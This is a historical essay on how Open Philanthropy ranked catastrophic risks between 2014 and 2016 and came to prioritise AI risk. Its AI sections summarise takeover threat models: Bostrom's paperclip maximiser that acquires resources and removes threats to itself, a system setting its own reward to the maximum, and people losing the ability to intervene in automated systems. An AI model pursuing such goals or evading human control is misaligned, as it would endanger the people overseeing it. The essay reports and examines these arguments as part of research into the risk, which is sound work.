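Experts disagreed most sharply about geomagnetic storms, in which eruptions on the sun disturb Earth's magnetic field and send abnormal currents through power lines. In March 1989 a storm shut down Québec's grid within minutes, though the power company restored 83 percent of the supply within nine hours. A storm in 1859 was about twice as strong, but there was little electrical equipment for it to damage. John Kappenman, a consultant who had contributed to many of the published studies, said the worst storm in 100 to 200 years could destroy large transformers around the world and cut off power for years. Coefficient Giving's *Geomagnetic Storms* noted that the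 US Department of Homeland Security had found no other source for such extreme estimates. Berger cited a model in which a comparable storm might black out about 10 percent of the American population for two weeks to two years.

Berger ranked the potential harm from nuclear weapons alongside that of his top candidates, but left them off his shortlist because other donors already funded work on them. He also took climate change seriously, but other donors already funded most work on it, except for geoengineering. Reflecting sunlight to cool the planet might be a quick and cheap response if warming turned out worse than expected, but one small country might be able to afford to do it alone, which could start a conflict. Some critics feared that even researching geoengineering would weaken support for cutting emissions. Berger thought this unlikely, and wanted to fund research and work on rules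 without promoting its use.

Biosecurity covered natural pandemics, biological weapons and research that somebody could misuse. Influenza and other natural pandemics seemed the greatest threat at the time, but advances in biotechnology might create worse ones. Preparations such as disease surveillance could help against both.

Berger and his colleagues found the following levels of annual spending:

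| Risk | Governments | Foundations and private donors |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | About $20 million in the US | The nonprofit B612 Foundation hoped to raise $450 million over 12 years for a telescope |
| Volcanoes | A relatively small amount, mostly for basic research | No major organization focused on the humanitarian risk |
| Geomagnetic storms | No estimate | Very little |
| Antibiotic resistance | No estimate | Less than $10 million |
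| Nuclear weapons | No estimate | Tens of millions of dollars |
| Climate change | No estimate | Hundreds of millions of dollars in the US |
| Biosecurity | About $5 billion in the US (2012) | Little, mainly from the Skoll Global Threats Fund |
| Geoengineering | Most of about $10 million worldwide | No foundation program, though Bill Gates supported some research |

Asteroid work later attracted much more public money. Axios' *Who's really spending longtermist billions* (2022) reported that NASA's planetary defense program would receive $142.7 million a year, on top of the $324.5 million cost of deliberately crashing a spacecraft into a small asteroid.

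### The shortlist of June 2014

Berger thought global catastrophic risks as a group did well on importance and neglectedness but poorly on tractability. A catastrophe would be devastating by definition. Governments and insurers had little reason to prepare, partly because much of the benefit would go to future generations. On tractability, he shared Karnofsky's 2012 worry that a donor might never learn whether a grant had reduced the danger, and he thought humanity might have only one chance to respond correctly. He tentatively decided that importance and neglectedness outweighed the poor tractability.

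He then shortlisted biosecurity, geoengineering and potential risks from AI, in that order, though his colleagues disagreed about AI. He thought each could do enough direct harm to change the course of civilization, and might have at least a 1 percent chance of doing so in the next 50 to 100 years, although he called this very difficult to quantify. Foundations paid little attention to any of them.

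### Biosecurity comes first

Howie Lempel took over the work on catastrophic risks that autumn, while Berger concentrated on US policy. In *Update on Open Philanthropy Project*, Karnofsky (2014) reported in October that Lempel was studying biosecurity and geoengineering in more depth. Beckstead was investigating other risks as a contractor and would join the staff in December.

By March 2015, according to GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project update*, the staff had met the spirit of their 2014 goal of making multi-year commitments, about a month late. They had also decided to keep a longer list of priorities and commit large sums only where they found an outstanding grant or person. Within six months they wanted to be in the late stages of at least one "big bet", meaning a grant of $5 million or more, or a full-time hire. They gave themselves a moderate chance of success and planned to concentrate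 on fewer causes if they failed.

Biosecurity ranked first. The staff thought it was the risk most likely to cause a massive disruption of civilization, except possibly AI, and were fairly convinced that the world could prepare better. It also suited a full-time specialist, because governments already spent so much that an outsider would struggle to find the gaps. A donor that found them might influence far more money than it gave. A specialist could also weigh preparations for the next flu pandemic against work on engineered diseases that might be decades away. The Ebola outbreak in West Africa had drawn attention to the field, but the staff did not expect other funders to fund most of the good opportunities soon.

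Four areas shared second place: geoengineering, AI, geomagnetic storms, and work that could reduce several risks at once, such as improving food security. Few people worked on geoengineering or AI risk, so a specialist in either might have to persuade researchers to enter the field before there was much to fund. The remaining risks ranked lower because a massive disruption seemed highly unlikely or because the staff had found fewer useful projects that still needed money.

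The ranking was therefore partly a plan for hiring, so the staff could put biosecurity first without being sure that pandemics were more dangerous than AI.

### What closer study could settle

The work on geomagnetic storms shows how much of the uncertainty further research could remove. In the fall of 2014, Lempel asked David Roodman, a consultant who had previously reviewed evidence on immigration for the project, to assess the danger. Roodman recalled in GiveWell's *Geomagnetic storms* (2015) that he had never heard of such storms before. His *Geomagnetic Storms* (July 2015) tentatively found the historical record surprisingly reassuring. This work strengthened the staff's view that Kappenman's estimate was too high.

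Roodman knew less about what a severe storm would do to the grid. He examined cases of failed transformers, correlations between storms and failures, field tests and mathematical models. In August, he wrote in *Coming down to earth* (Roodman, 2015) that he still could not rule out "a blackout spanning states and lasting months". Months of research had made one scenario seem less likely, but had not shown how much money the problem deserved. He emphasized on the GiveWell blog that his views on funding were his own and that Open Philanthropy would still have to weigh storms against other causes.

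Most of the other comparisons were based on less evidence. When a reader asked why the summary of the March 2015 ranking called some scenarios "somewhat conjunctive", Karnofsky replied in the comments that they required several specific events to happen together. For the most uncertain risks, he wrote on the GiveWell blog, counting such requirements was "most of what we have to go on" for judging which was more likely. This is a reasonable way to rank two vague scenarios, but the result depends on how many steps someone divides each one into.

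The staff also judged neglectedness inconsistently. They counted biosecurity as neglected because foundations gave little to it, even though it received $5 billion a year of government money. But Berger called asteroids more crowded than other risks, although the US government spent only about $20 million a year on them. He argued that foundations have different incentives from governments and can influence how governments spend. That argument could justify ignoring some public money, but it applied to asteroids too, and the investigators had considered paying for lobbying on a new telescope. The better reason to rank asteroids low was that astronomers had already removed most of the danger.

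Measurement therefore mainly helped the staff rule out causes. They could set asteroids aside because the risk was well measured and small. The leading candidates remained partly because nobody could show that their risks were small. Keeping them for that reason was in tension with Karnofsky's 2011 argument that donors should heavily discount rough estimates. That objection applied least to biosecurity, since pandemics had killed tens of millions of people within the previous century.

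The staff were open about all of this. GiveWell had warned in 2013 that it faced "deep judgment calls" on which even its staff might disagree, and Berger wrote that he had low confidence in his shortlist. He also noted that most of the people he could find who compared catastrophic risks had ties to effective altruism, as GiveWell did. Their agreement was therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts would have been.

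### Catastrophes short of extinction

The ranking also depended on how much a disaster matters if humanity survives it. The philosopher Derek Parfit had argued that the difference between a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people and one that kills everyone is far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only extinction ends human history. Many people who cared about the distant future concluded that donors should concentrate almost entirely on preventing extinction.

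In August 2015, Beckstead disagreed in GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks*. He accepted for the sake of argument that humanity's long-term potential matters more than anything else. He called the deaths of hundreds of millions of people a level 1 event and human extinction a level 2 event, and argued for a "dual focus" on both.

Like Karnofsky in the January 2014 meeting with MIRI, Beckstead thought civilization might never fully recover from such a disaster. He added that level 1 events are much more likely than extinction. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of extinction this century is 0.1 percent and the chance of a level 1 event is 10 percent. If civilization permanently failed to recover from just one in a hundred such events, they would threaten the long-term future as much as extinction would. Beckstead gave no figures, but guessed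 that for most risks the two threats were roughly comparable.

Beckstead compared humanity to a sapling whose owner knows little about trees. If a storm tore off 40 percent of its branches, the sapling might survive, but its owner could not be sure it would still become a great redwood. Historians disagree about why the Industrial Revolution happened. David Christian told him that some form of industrialization was essentially inevitable once people could pass on enough knowledge, while Joel Mokyr thought it had required an unusual scientific culture in Europe. If Mokyr is right, a disaster that destroyed the main centers of science might halt rapid progress for a very long time. Such a disaster might also help authoritarian governments gain power or leave less careful people in charge of dangerous technology.

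History offers little evidence either way. The World Wars and the 1918 flu each killed less than about 5 percent of the world's population, and progress continued. The Black Death killed a far larger share, and Colin Rust, a reader, pointed out that it had raised wages and weakened serfdom in Western Europe. Beckstead replied that it struck before rapid progress began, so it could not show whether a similar disaster would interrupt progress now. Another reader, Soeren Mindermann, suggested that a catastrophe might give people more time to prepare for technologies such as AI, but Beckstead expected it to damage the institutions that would do the preparing.

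Shulman agreed with most of the essay but distinguished the size of a risk from the good an additional dollar could do in reducing it. If governments ignored the most extreme versions of each disaster, donors might find better opportunities in working on those, even if lesser disasters were just as important overall. Beckstead answered that most level 1 events were about as neglected as level 2 events. Disaster shelters were the best example of Shulman's point, but Beckstead had already studied them and found limited room for improvement.

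Beckstead wrote that the staff might substantially change their approach if they came to reject his conclusion. A donor who cared only about extinction would have little reason to fund work on geomagnetic storms or ordinary flu, and would look mainly at engineered diseases and AI. He thought AI was the risk for which extinction might most plausibly be about as likely as a lesser catastrophe.

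## How AI risk rose from disputed candidate to leading cause, 2014 and 2015

In January 2014, well before Beckstead's essay, GiveWell's staff began a shallow investigation of AI risk. They already knew the arguments for concern and wanted to find out whether most AI researchers had good reasons for ignoring those arguments or had not thought about them.

Karnofsky had begun to suspect the second. After GiveWell moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. In his 2016 account for Open Philanthropy, he recalled hearing that their colleagues mostly had no interest in MIRI's topics or feared looking unserious if they discussed them. These colleagues did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the danger.

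### Three conversations

Between February and April 2014, Berger interviewed three computer science professors, and GiveWell published notes on each conversation. Jacob Steinhardt joined him for the first two.

Tom Mitchell, who chaired the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, was the least worried. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014*, he considered computer viruses and disputes over private data more serious, and thought very advanced AI was probably not a significant concern for the next 20 to 40 years. He argued that criminals gain from better viruses, but researchers have little incentive to build an AI that threatens society. He could imagine a threat arising by accident in the very long run. His program, the Never-Ending Language Learner, learned passively, but researchers wanted to make such systems more active, perhaps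 by letting them send emails, and people might one day struggle to understand what the systems were doing. He thought researchers should consider these questions "at least a little bit".

Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-author of a standard AI textbook, thought the risks needed attention immediately. A small improvement to an algorithm could earn a company billions of dollars, and he expected a race to deploy powerful AI, as with nuclear weapons. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014*, he explained why his colleagues said so little about the danger, and none of his reasons bore on whether it was real. The subject had long belonged to science fiction and the fringe of the field, some researchers took warnings as attacks on their work, and most were busy with more immediate problems. They also had no technical framework for studying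 it.

Russell drew a distinction similar to Karnofsky's between tools and agents. He thought a "theorem-prover", which can only judge whether statements are true, would be less dangerous than an agent because it would rely on people to act on its answers. He still worried about who would control such a system.

Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University saw no evidence that machines were likely to improve themselves at an ever faster rate, though he did not rule it out. He saw memory as one obstacle. GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* gives his example of CALO, an assistant program that could run for only about a week before it filled its disks. He also saw little economic reason to automate tasks that people already did well. He worried more about near-term crime, such as bots that spread false information to move share prices. But he thought AI researchers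 might be poorly placed to judge safety, just as the developers of jet propulsion might not have known whether others would use it for speed records or bombers. He expected research grants to attract more academics to the subject.

Mitchell and Dietterich had given reasons to think the danger was distant, but neither had argued against the claim that a powerful AI with the wrong goals would be dangerous. Three interviews are a small sample, and Russell was not a typical researcher, since he already advised the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge.

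### The disagreement of June 2014

Berger put AI third on his June 2014 shortlist but doubted it belonged there. In his post for GiveWell, he wrote that most academic researchers seemed not to consider powerful autonomous agents a substantial risk, and that he was inclined to defer to them. He remained interested because he had seen no rigorous public assessment by credible AI researchers that justified this lack of concern. He thought such an assessment might be worth funding even if it showed they were right. If GiveWell did pursue AI, he expected to spend less on it than on biosecurity or geoengineering.

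Karnofsky added a note to the same post saying he found the cause considerably more promising. He accepted that most experts saw little useful preparation to do yet, but thought the stakes justified the work even if the chance of having an impact was relatively low. He wanted full-time, reasonably well-funded groups to plan for major advances in AI with help from mainstream computer scientists, and he knew of none. He guessed that this inactivity came from neglect rather than "justified confidence that action is not needed now", and he hoped to make AI risk a priority if that proved correct.

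Berger and Karnofsky disagreed partly about whether the researchers' lack of concern counted as expert opinion. Berger took it as a judgment that deserved some deference, while Karnofsky suspected that many of the researchers had never made a judgment.

### The reception of *Superintelligence*

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom argued that the first machine far more intelligent than people might gain enough power to shape the future alone. It could have almost any goal, however intelligent it was, and most goals would give it a reason to acquire resources and remove threats to itself. In one simplified example, an AI that manages a factory is programmed to make as many paperclips as possible, so it turns the Earth and then much of the universe into paperclips. The machine may understand what its makers wanted, but it pursues the goal they programmed.

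Karnofsky had skimmed the book before its release. He thought it made much the same case as MIRI, only more clearly and carefully, and he expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead, public figures praised it, and Russell agreed that there was a value alignment problem. Karnofsky's friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues, which meant those colleagues could not have been withholding a rebuttal to them.

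Some critics responded in "The Myth of AI", a discussion on the website Edge.org. Russell replied there that many of them were attacking weak arguments, such as the idea that machines would spontaneously become conscious and evil. GiveWell's August 2015 report on the cause, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, quotes his own argument in its notes, which is about optimization. If a system controls many variables but its goal depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, because the goal does nothing to limit them. When people care about one of those other variables, the result that best achieves the system's goal can be terrible for them. For example, if a self-driving car is programmed only to arrive quickly, nothing in its goal makes it slow down on a residential street.

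GiveWell's staff considered the Edge discussion broadly representative of the case against worrying, and found that case largely unconvincing.

### The conference, the letter and Musk's gift

The staff paused their investigation when they learned that the Future of Life Institute, a new volunteer-run group, was planning a conference on AI. Howie Lempel and Steinhardt represented Open Philanthropy at the conference, held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from January 2 to 5, 2015. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the sessions covered economics, law, the prospects for human-level AI, and whether AI might set off an "intelligence explosion" of rapid self-improvement. Mitchell gave a talk, Dietterich joined a panel on law and ethics, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky took part in the intelligence explosion session.

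The organizers did not admit journalists or let anyone share a participant's statements without permission. Some of the evidence that changed Open Philanthropy's position came from conversations there, which outsiders therefore cannot check.

The conference led to an open letter, which more than 70 researchers had signed by January 11, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The letter called for more research to ensure that AI systems are "robust and beneficial" and do what people want. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reproduces the text. The co-founders of DeepMind signed it, as did those of Vicarious, the company Good Ventures had invested in. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time AI Magazine printed the letter later that year.

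On January 15, Elon Musk, who headed SpaceX and Tesla and had spoken at the conference, gave the Institute $10 million for research. Siegel (2015) quoted his reason in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". The gift showed that money was available, but it was not independent evidence of danger, because Musk was responding to the same letter.

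In March, Open Philanthropy (2015) called the conference "a major update" and described AI risk as highly important and worth investing in. It still ranked biosecurity first.

### What the experts' silence showed

Karnofsky had supposed since 2007 that experts had strong counterarguments they were not bothering to publish. If that was true, a widely discussed book and a conference on the same subject should have brought some of them into the open. He saw none that he found strong, so he concluded that he had been wrong.

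The strength of this inference depends on how likely the experts were to speak up. Suppose Karnofsky had thought there was a 50 percent chance that strong counterarguments existed, and an 80 percent chance that, if they did, they would have appeared by early 2015. Their absence would then lower the chance that they existed to about 17 percent. If busy researchers had only a 20 percent chance of speaking up, it would fall only to about 44 percent. The conference strengthens the inference because its participants had set aside several days for the subject and could easily have raised objections. But researchers who thought the whole topic was worthless had less reason to attend.

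The signatures are weaker evidence. The letter did not mention superintelligence or extinction. A research document attached to it discussed the intelligence explosion, but quoted an earlier panel of AI researchers as having felt "overall skepticism" about the prospect. Bostrom and Yudkowsky signed the letter, but so did Mitchell and Dietterich, who could have done so without changing anything they had told Berger. Since people with such different views could all accept the letter, a signature is little evidence of which view someone held. Karnofsky later agreed that the letter did not clearly endorse Bostrom's arguments, and said he had relied on everything he knew, including reports from the conference.

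In the August 2015 report, the staff tried to infer more from the signatures. If the signatories meant to support research on losing control of AI, that was a reason to take the problem seriously. If they did not, the staff argued, signing without a public disclaimer suggested that they had not engaged with the question. That was also concerning, because the people best placed to examine the danger might be failing to do so. On this reasoning, a signature counts as a reason for concern whatever the signatory believed. But a researcher who only wants reliable software has no reason to add a disclaimer about superintelligence to a letter that never mentions it.

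Karnofsky had lost his main reason for dismissing AI risk, but he still needed positive reasons to think the risk was serious.

### The August 2015 report

The staff set out those reasons in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Open Philanthropy's copy of the August report. They considered Bostrom's scenario highly speculative but plausible. People probably dominate other species because of their intellectual advantages, so machines that became much more capable than people might dominate them through competition for resources rather than malice. Even a small advantage might be enough, because a relatively short period of evolution from prehuman ancestors to humans turned a mammal with limited influence into one that affects the whole biosphere.

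Steinhardt explained why such machines might be harder to make safe than other technology. Engineers can show that a bridge is safe by measuring a few well-understood properties, because the bridge has only a few tasks, such as not falling down. An AI agent might work in a huge variety of situations, and its abilities might change too quickly for trial and error. He also thought machines learn facts more easily than values. A program with a false belief makes wrong predictions and can correct itself, but it might never get evidence that its goals are wrong.

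The report also covered misuse, partly on Amodei's advice. Governments could use machine learning to analyze vast amounts of surveillance data, and attackers could turn internet-connected cars into weapons. A more advanced system might plan a country's military strategy. If one nation expected a rival to obtain such a system, nuclear deterrence could become unstable. Amodei thought this might be one of the most serious and least studied risks of AI, and one of the hardest to address. The staff considered misuse potentially as important as loss of control, although MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had paid it less attention.

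They were uncertain about almost every step of the argument. Nobody knew when machines would match people at most tasks. Specialized systems might transform the world first, or useful tools might arrive before agents, as Karnofsky had argued in 2012. Intelligence far beyond the human level might bring only limited advantages. A system with a badly chosen goal might satisfy it harmlessly by setting its own reward to the maximum. The change from subhuman to superhuman ability could also be slow, as it was in chess, where programs took decades to go from competing with the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone.

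The staff concluded that this uncertainty, the plausible danger, and the extremely large stakes together favored preparation. They gave no probability of disaster, so readers who found the scenario less plausible had no estimate to dispute.

They took more seriously the objection that early work might be wasted. The largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away, and by then other people might understand the problem better and make early research redundant. The staff answered that building a research field takes years and that AI might advance faster than expected. In a survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, many researchers gave a 10 percent chance that within ten years machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The staff had not vetted those estimates.

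Amodei and Steinhardt suggested problems that researchers could already study, such as how a system can learn values from people, detect when its predictions may be badly wrong, and handle unfamiliar conditions. The staff thought it was too early to campaign for regulation.

### A grant in a suddenly crowded field

Musk had just promised about ten times what MIRI or the Future of Humanity Institute spent in a year, which made it harder to tell whether AI risk was still neglected. The Future of Life Institute invited research proposals for the first $6 million of the gift. Open Philanthropy followed the competition closely so that it could fund good projects that would otherwise go unfunded.

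About 300 applicants requested nearly $100 million in total. Lempel reviewed the first round with Amodei's help, and around May Open Philanthropy told the Institute to expect at least $1 million. Representatives of Open Philanthropy attended the late June meeting where a panel chose the winners. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), Open Philanthropy settled on $1,186,000 because that was enough to fund all the proposals the panel considered strongest. The 37 winners included three projects on learning human preferences from behavior, a MIRI project on superintelligent systems, a study of human control over AI weapons, and a new center for AI policy at Oxford and Cambridge.

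The field seems to have had room for more money, but far less than applicants requested. They asked for about $94 million more than Musk had made available for the round, yet Open Philanthropy could fund the remaining strong proposals with about $1.2 million. Part of the shortage came from Musk's terms, which required the Institute to pay out $2 million in each of three years. One- and two-year projects would have left money unspent in later years, so Open Philanthropy encouraged some applicants to spread their budgets over a longer period.

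The staff knew that some of the projects might have found money elsewhere. They made the grant anyway because this was the first competition to offer mainstream academics money for AI safety research, and they feared that good applicants who lost might abandon the subject.

They also had complaints about the process. They found significantly fewer very strong proposals in the first round than the Institute had implied while seeking their money. Pressure to keep budgets low led some applicants to consider withdrawing, and the winning projects included little work on deep learning.

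Open Philanthropy also disclosed several personal ties. The applicants included one of its paid scientific advisors and five people associated with the Future of Humanity Institute, where Beckstead had worked. MIRI submitted two proposals, and its executive director shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. Readers could take these ties into account, and the ties also show how hard it was to find knowledgeable people outside one social network.

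In a September 2015 update for GiveWell, the staff admitted that their progress had been "suboptimal in hindsight". They thought they could have recommended the same grant after less work and spent the time saved searching for a biosecurity specialist. The grant was also far below the $5 million they had used to define a "big bet".

Lempel and Daniel Dewey later assessed the grant in Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). About eight of the 37 projects had fallen below the funding cutoff before the grant, though the Institute might have supported some of them by giving others less. Six of the eight had gone fairly well, and two had made less progress than expected. Lempel thought Open Philanthropy's involvement had been worth the money but was less confident that it had been worth his time. The competition would have gone ahead without the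 grant, so the grant probably had little effect on the field's growth. Both men had worked on the competition, which makes their modest assessment more credible than praise would have been.

The experience still raised AI's priority. In March 2015 the staff had thought too few people worked on AI risk to justify a full-time specialist, but by September they saw interest and projects growing quickly. They contracted Dewey to survey the field. This work and the search for a biosecurity specialist became their top priorities in global catastrophic risks for the next six months.

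### Karnofsky's explanation in 2016

In September 2016, Karnofsky published the document used in earlier sections, explaining why he had changed his mind about AI, effective altruism and work without feedback loops. He considered his mistake about hidden counterarguments the most important reason his view of AI had changed. He now believed that no academic field covered AI risk, because it combined technical and social questions and had little to do with recognizable near-term problems. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought about it more than Bostrom or MIRI's staff.

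His other reasons included that advances in machine learning had weakened his case for tools and that MIRI had become better organized. During 2015 he had also changed his estimate of when transformative AI (AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did) would arrive, which made the cause more appealing.

Karnofsky's opinion of effective altruists improved as he met more of them in San Francisco and on visits to Britain in 2014 and 2015. He had expected them to argue from tiny probabilities, but found that key people at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute usually tried to show that their scenarios had at least a 1 or 10 percent chance. Carl Shulman particularly impressed him by reading research as critically as GiveWell did. Open Philanthropy had also used its own criteria to choose farm animal welfare and biosecurity, two causes effective altruists already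 favored. By then, Karnofsky had stopped assuming that successful people in other fields had better judgment about such causes, because many were too busy to think about them carefully.

Karnofsky's doubts about work without feedback loops weakened as he read more history. GiveWell Labs had examined 100 claimed successes of philanthropy, and more of them impressed him than he had expected. Many had turned out close to what the donors planned. Research institutions such as Bell Labs had produced great value with little competition or accountability. He also admired the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who used fairly simple logic to defend conclusions that many people found repugnant, including the decriminalization of homosexual acts. In hindsight, Bentham seemed far ahead of his time. Karnofsky still considered feedback very valuable, but he no longer thought it was necessary for doing good.

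Documents from the time support parts of this account. The March 2015 update confirms that the conference was important. But Karnofsky's June 2014 note shows that he already suspected AI risk was neglected and hoped to prioritize it, so the book's reception and the conference strengthened a view he was already forming. His broader change of outlook is harder to check. He admitted that he had not kept good records of his historical reading, and he chose his examples after changing his mind. People also remember thinkers like Bentham partly because they turned out to be right. Karnofsky recognized this survivorship bias but doubted that it explained everything he had found.

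The reasons he gave also reinforced one another. Trusting effective altruists more made him more willing to believe their arguments about AI, and taking AI risk more seriously made effective altruists look more perceptive. By his own reasoning in 2011, pieces of evidence should count for less when they are not independent. The agreement about philanthropic causes was not fully independent either, because some staff who chose Open Philanthropy's causes belonged to the effective altruism movement.

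Karnofsky acknowledged that his social circle had played a part. He shared a house with Beckstead, who had much closer ties to the movement, but he thought this influence was relatively minor. He may have underestimated it, since people are poor judges of how their friends affect their opinions.

He did not think he had been stubborn or made a simple logical error in the earlier years, but he acknowledged that better-informed people had rationally disagreed with him. He also wrote that his new views might be at least as flawed as his old ones.

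## The staff and technical advisors who informed the decision, 2013 to 2017

About ten people did most of the work behind Open Philanthropy's decision to prioritize risks from advanced AI. Some were on its staff, and others were technical advisors, AI researchers it consulted regularly who were not on its grantmaking staff. Karnofsky thought his social circle had played only a minor part in his change of mind, but his closest technical advisors on AI were also his friends.

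| Person | Background | Role at Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|
| Howie Lempel | Had studied the Pew Charitable Trusts, a large American foundation, for the project | Led work on catastrophic risks from autumn 2014 |
| Nick Beckstead | Philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute | Contractor in autumn 2014, staff member from December 2014 |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Former executive director of MIRI | Joined the staff during 2015 |
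| Daniel Dewey | Had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute | Contractor in 2015, program officer for AI in 2016 |
| Dario Amodei | At Stanford in 2013, Baidu by August 2015 and OpenAI by March 2017 | Helped Karnofsky from 2011, scientific advisor by August 2015 |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Doctoral student in computer science at Stanford | Joined discussions with MIRI in 2013, scientific advisor by August 2015 |
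| Chris Olah | Machine learning researcher | Technical advisor by May 2016 |
| Paul Christiano | Researcher at OpenAI by March 2017 | Technical advisor by March 2017 |

### The staff

Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* that only six people spent more than half their time on Open Philanthropy at the start of 2015. They were Karnofsky, Tuna, Berger, Lempel, Beckstead and Roodman. None of them was an AI researcher, so they needed outsiders for technical judgments.

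In October 2014, Lempel was concentrating on biosecurity and geoengineering, and Karnofsky listed AI among several subjects that Lempel was investigating more briefly or asking others to investigate. Lempel later represented Open Philanthropy at the Puerto Rico conference and handled the grant to the Future of Life Institute.

Beckstead also worked on several causes, and in 2016 he was still helping to choose among the life sciences. In his 2016 account for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky wrote that he had become more exposed to the views of effective altruists partly through Beckstead, who was his housemate. He described his other housemates as mostly like himself, sympathetic to the movement's goals but not closely tied to it.

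Muehlhauser, who had written MIRI's formal reply to Karnofsky in 2012, was working for him in 2015. He reviewed surveys of AI researchers, studies of when computers might match the brain's processing power, and the record of earlier AI forecasts. In May 2016, Karnofsky used these reviews to estimate when transformative AI might arrive.

By early 2015, before Dewey started, Karnofsky already believed that the value alignment problem was a real risk, so Dewey's work mainly addressed whether a donor could do something useful about it. Dewey began on a trial basis, surveying the field to find out whether the cause could occupy a full-time specialist. In 2016 he became the program officer for AI, and Karnofsky and Beckstead also spent significant time on the subject.

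Three of these four staff members had worked for organizations that warned about AI. Dewey had been a research associate at MIRI and had worked at two other such groups. In May 2016, Open Philanthropy presented these connections as an advantage, arguing that a well-connected funder was less likely to do harm by accident. It also observed that few people at organizations concerned with AI risk had substantial experience in mainstream AI research. Anyone hiring for knowledge of the risk was therefore likely to hire from a small group who already took it seriously.

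Helen Toner, who had commented on Karnofsky's cluster thinking post as a reader in 2014, was on the staff by 2016. She and Nicole Ross led the preparation of grant recommendations and public explanations of grants for every cause, and the 2016 announcement does not link either of them to the choice of AI. Karnofsky expected other, unnamed colleagues to spend smaller amounts of time on AI. His summary of the team does not mention Ajeya Cotra, who later became known for forecasting transformative AI at Open Philanthropy, so there is no reason to count her among the people behind the decision.

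### How the advice worked

Open Philanthropy got most of the advice through conversation. It wrote in its August 2015 report that it knew of no single source that gave a basic sense of recent progress in AI, and that it had learned about this progress mainly by talking to researchers. Its staff had held many informal discussions with Amodei and Steinhardt about where the technology was heading.

Amodei reviewed that report's section on misuse and approved two passages that relied on what he had told the staff, one about government surveillance and one about how little the main AI risk organizations had studied misuse. The staff also drew on a conversation with him, together with their own knowledge of the field, when they judged that highly credentialed researchers had signed the 2015 open letter supporting AI safety research.

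Steinhardt made his arguments in writing and in conversation, and he attended the Puerto Rico conference with Lempel. One of his concerns was that people were increasingly handing tasks to automated systems they did not understand. The report cited the 2010 Flash Crash as an example, a sudden plunge in American share prices in which automated trading played a part. Steinhardt thought that if such systems took over executive functions in government and the economy, people might lose the ability to understand them or intervene.

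In the months before May 2016, the advisors Amodei, Steinhardt and Olah began writing a document on "core open problems", the kinds of reasoning that people can do and AI researchers had not yet reproduced. To get wider input, Open Philanthropy invited them to a meeting at its offices with three more early-career researchers from leading universities and companies, and all six then worked on the document together. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) hoped they would publish it but left the choice to them. He had already used their conclusions, so readers had to take his description of the work on trust.

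The advisors also helped the staff judge which results were important. When Dewey compiled a list of recent advances, he chose examples that the advisors thought had impressed or surprised academic researchers. He left out self-driving cars and IBM Watson's victory on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, though these might seem more significant to outsiders.

Karnofsky sometimes told the advisors which human abilities he thought would be hardest to reproduce, and usually found that their thinking was far ahead of his. He came to understand, for instance, that once a system has a good model of a problem and a way to evaluate solutions, producing ideas people would call creative is no longer a major challenge. Someone without technical training could easily have missed this, because creativity can look mysterious and distinctively human. The example also shows how poorly placed he was to notice if the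 advisors were wrong.

Open Philanthropy also asked the advisors about possible grants. In early 2016, they were helping the staff identify technical safety problems that money might help solve. The staff planned to consult close contacts first and then a wider group.

Christiano probably had less influence as an advisor on the original decision. In May 2016 Open Philanthropy cited his blog posts on AI safety, but Karnofsky did not name him among the advisors he spoke with most. By March 2017 he was a technical advisor. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017) described talking to advisors at industrial laboratories such as OpenAI and DeepMind, and to academics, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute.

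### The risk of an echo chamber

When Karnofsky announced the priority, he acknowledged that Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt were close friends whom he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. He also acknowledged that they were relatively junior and not a representative sample of AI researchers, and he saw risks in leaning too heavily on their thinking. In a companion post he worried that he and his colleagues were in an "echo chamber", in which their closest advisors and the effective altruism movement reinforced their belief that the cause was important.

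He relied on friends because the work required people who knew the latest research, would spend a lot of time on speculative questions that were unlikely to advance their careers, and were comfortable giving probabilities. He could also listen to the advisors argue with one another, and he learned much more from this than he would have from a brief interview with a famous professor. Ideally, he would have assembled leading researchers from many parts of AI and perhaps used the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see one another's reasoning and revise. But he thought this might take years or be impossible to arrange.

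Karnofsky acknowledged that his conclusions depended on the advisors being strong researchers who thought carefully about which abilities would be hard to automate, were well enough connected to notice relevant discoveries elsewhere, and accurately reported which opinions were common in the field and which were not. He had formed his view of them over a long period and did not expect strangers to share it. He could think of only two ways for outsiders to check his conclusion, which were to become experts themselves or to build equally trusting relationships with experts.

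Karnofsky gave a broader defense in Open Philanthropy's April 2016 essay on "hits-based giving". This means supporting projects that will probably fail, because a few enormous successes may do most of the good. His interest in effective giving, he wrote, had led him to befriend, and live with, people who shared it. He argued that if he barred his friends from advising him or seeking grants, he would lose the opinions he valued most and might miss one of the few projects that mattered.

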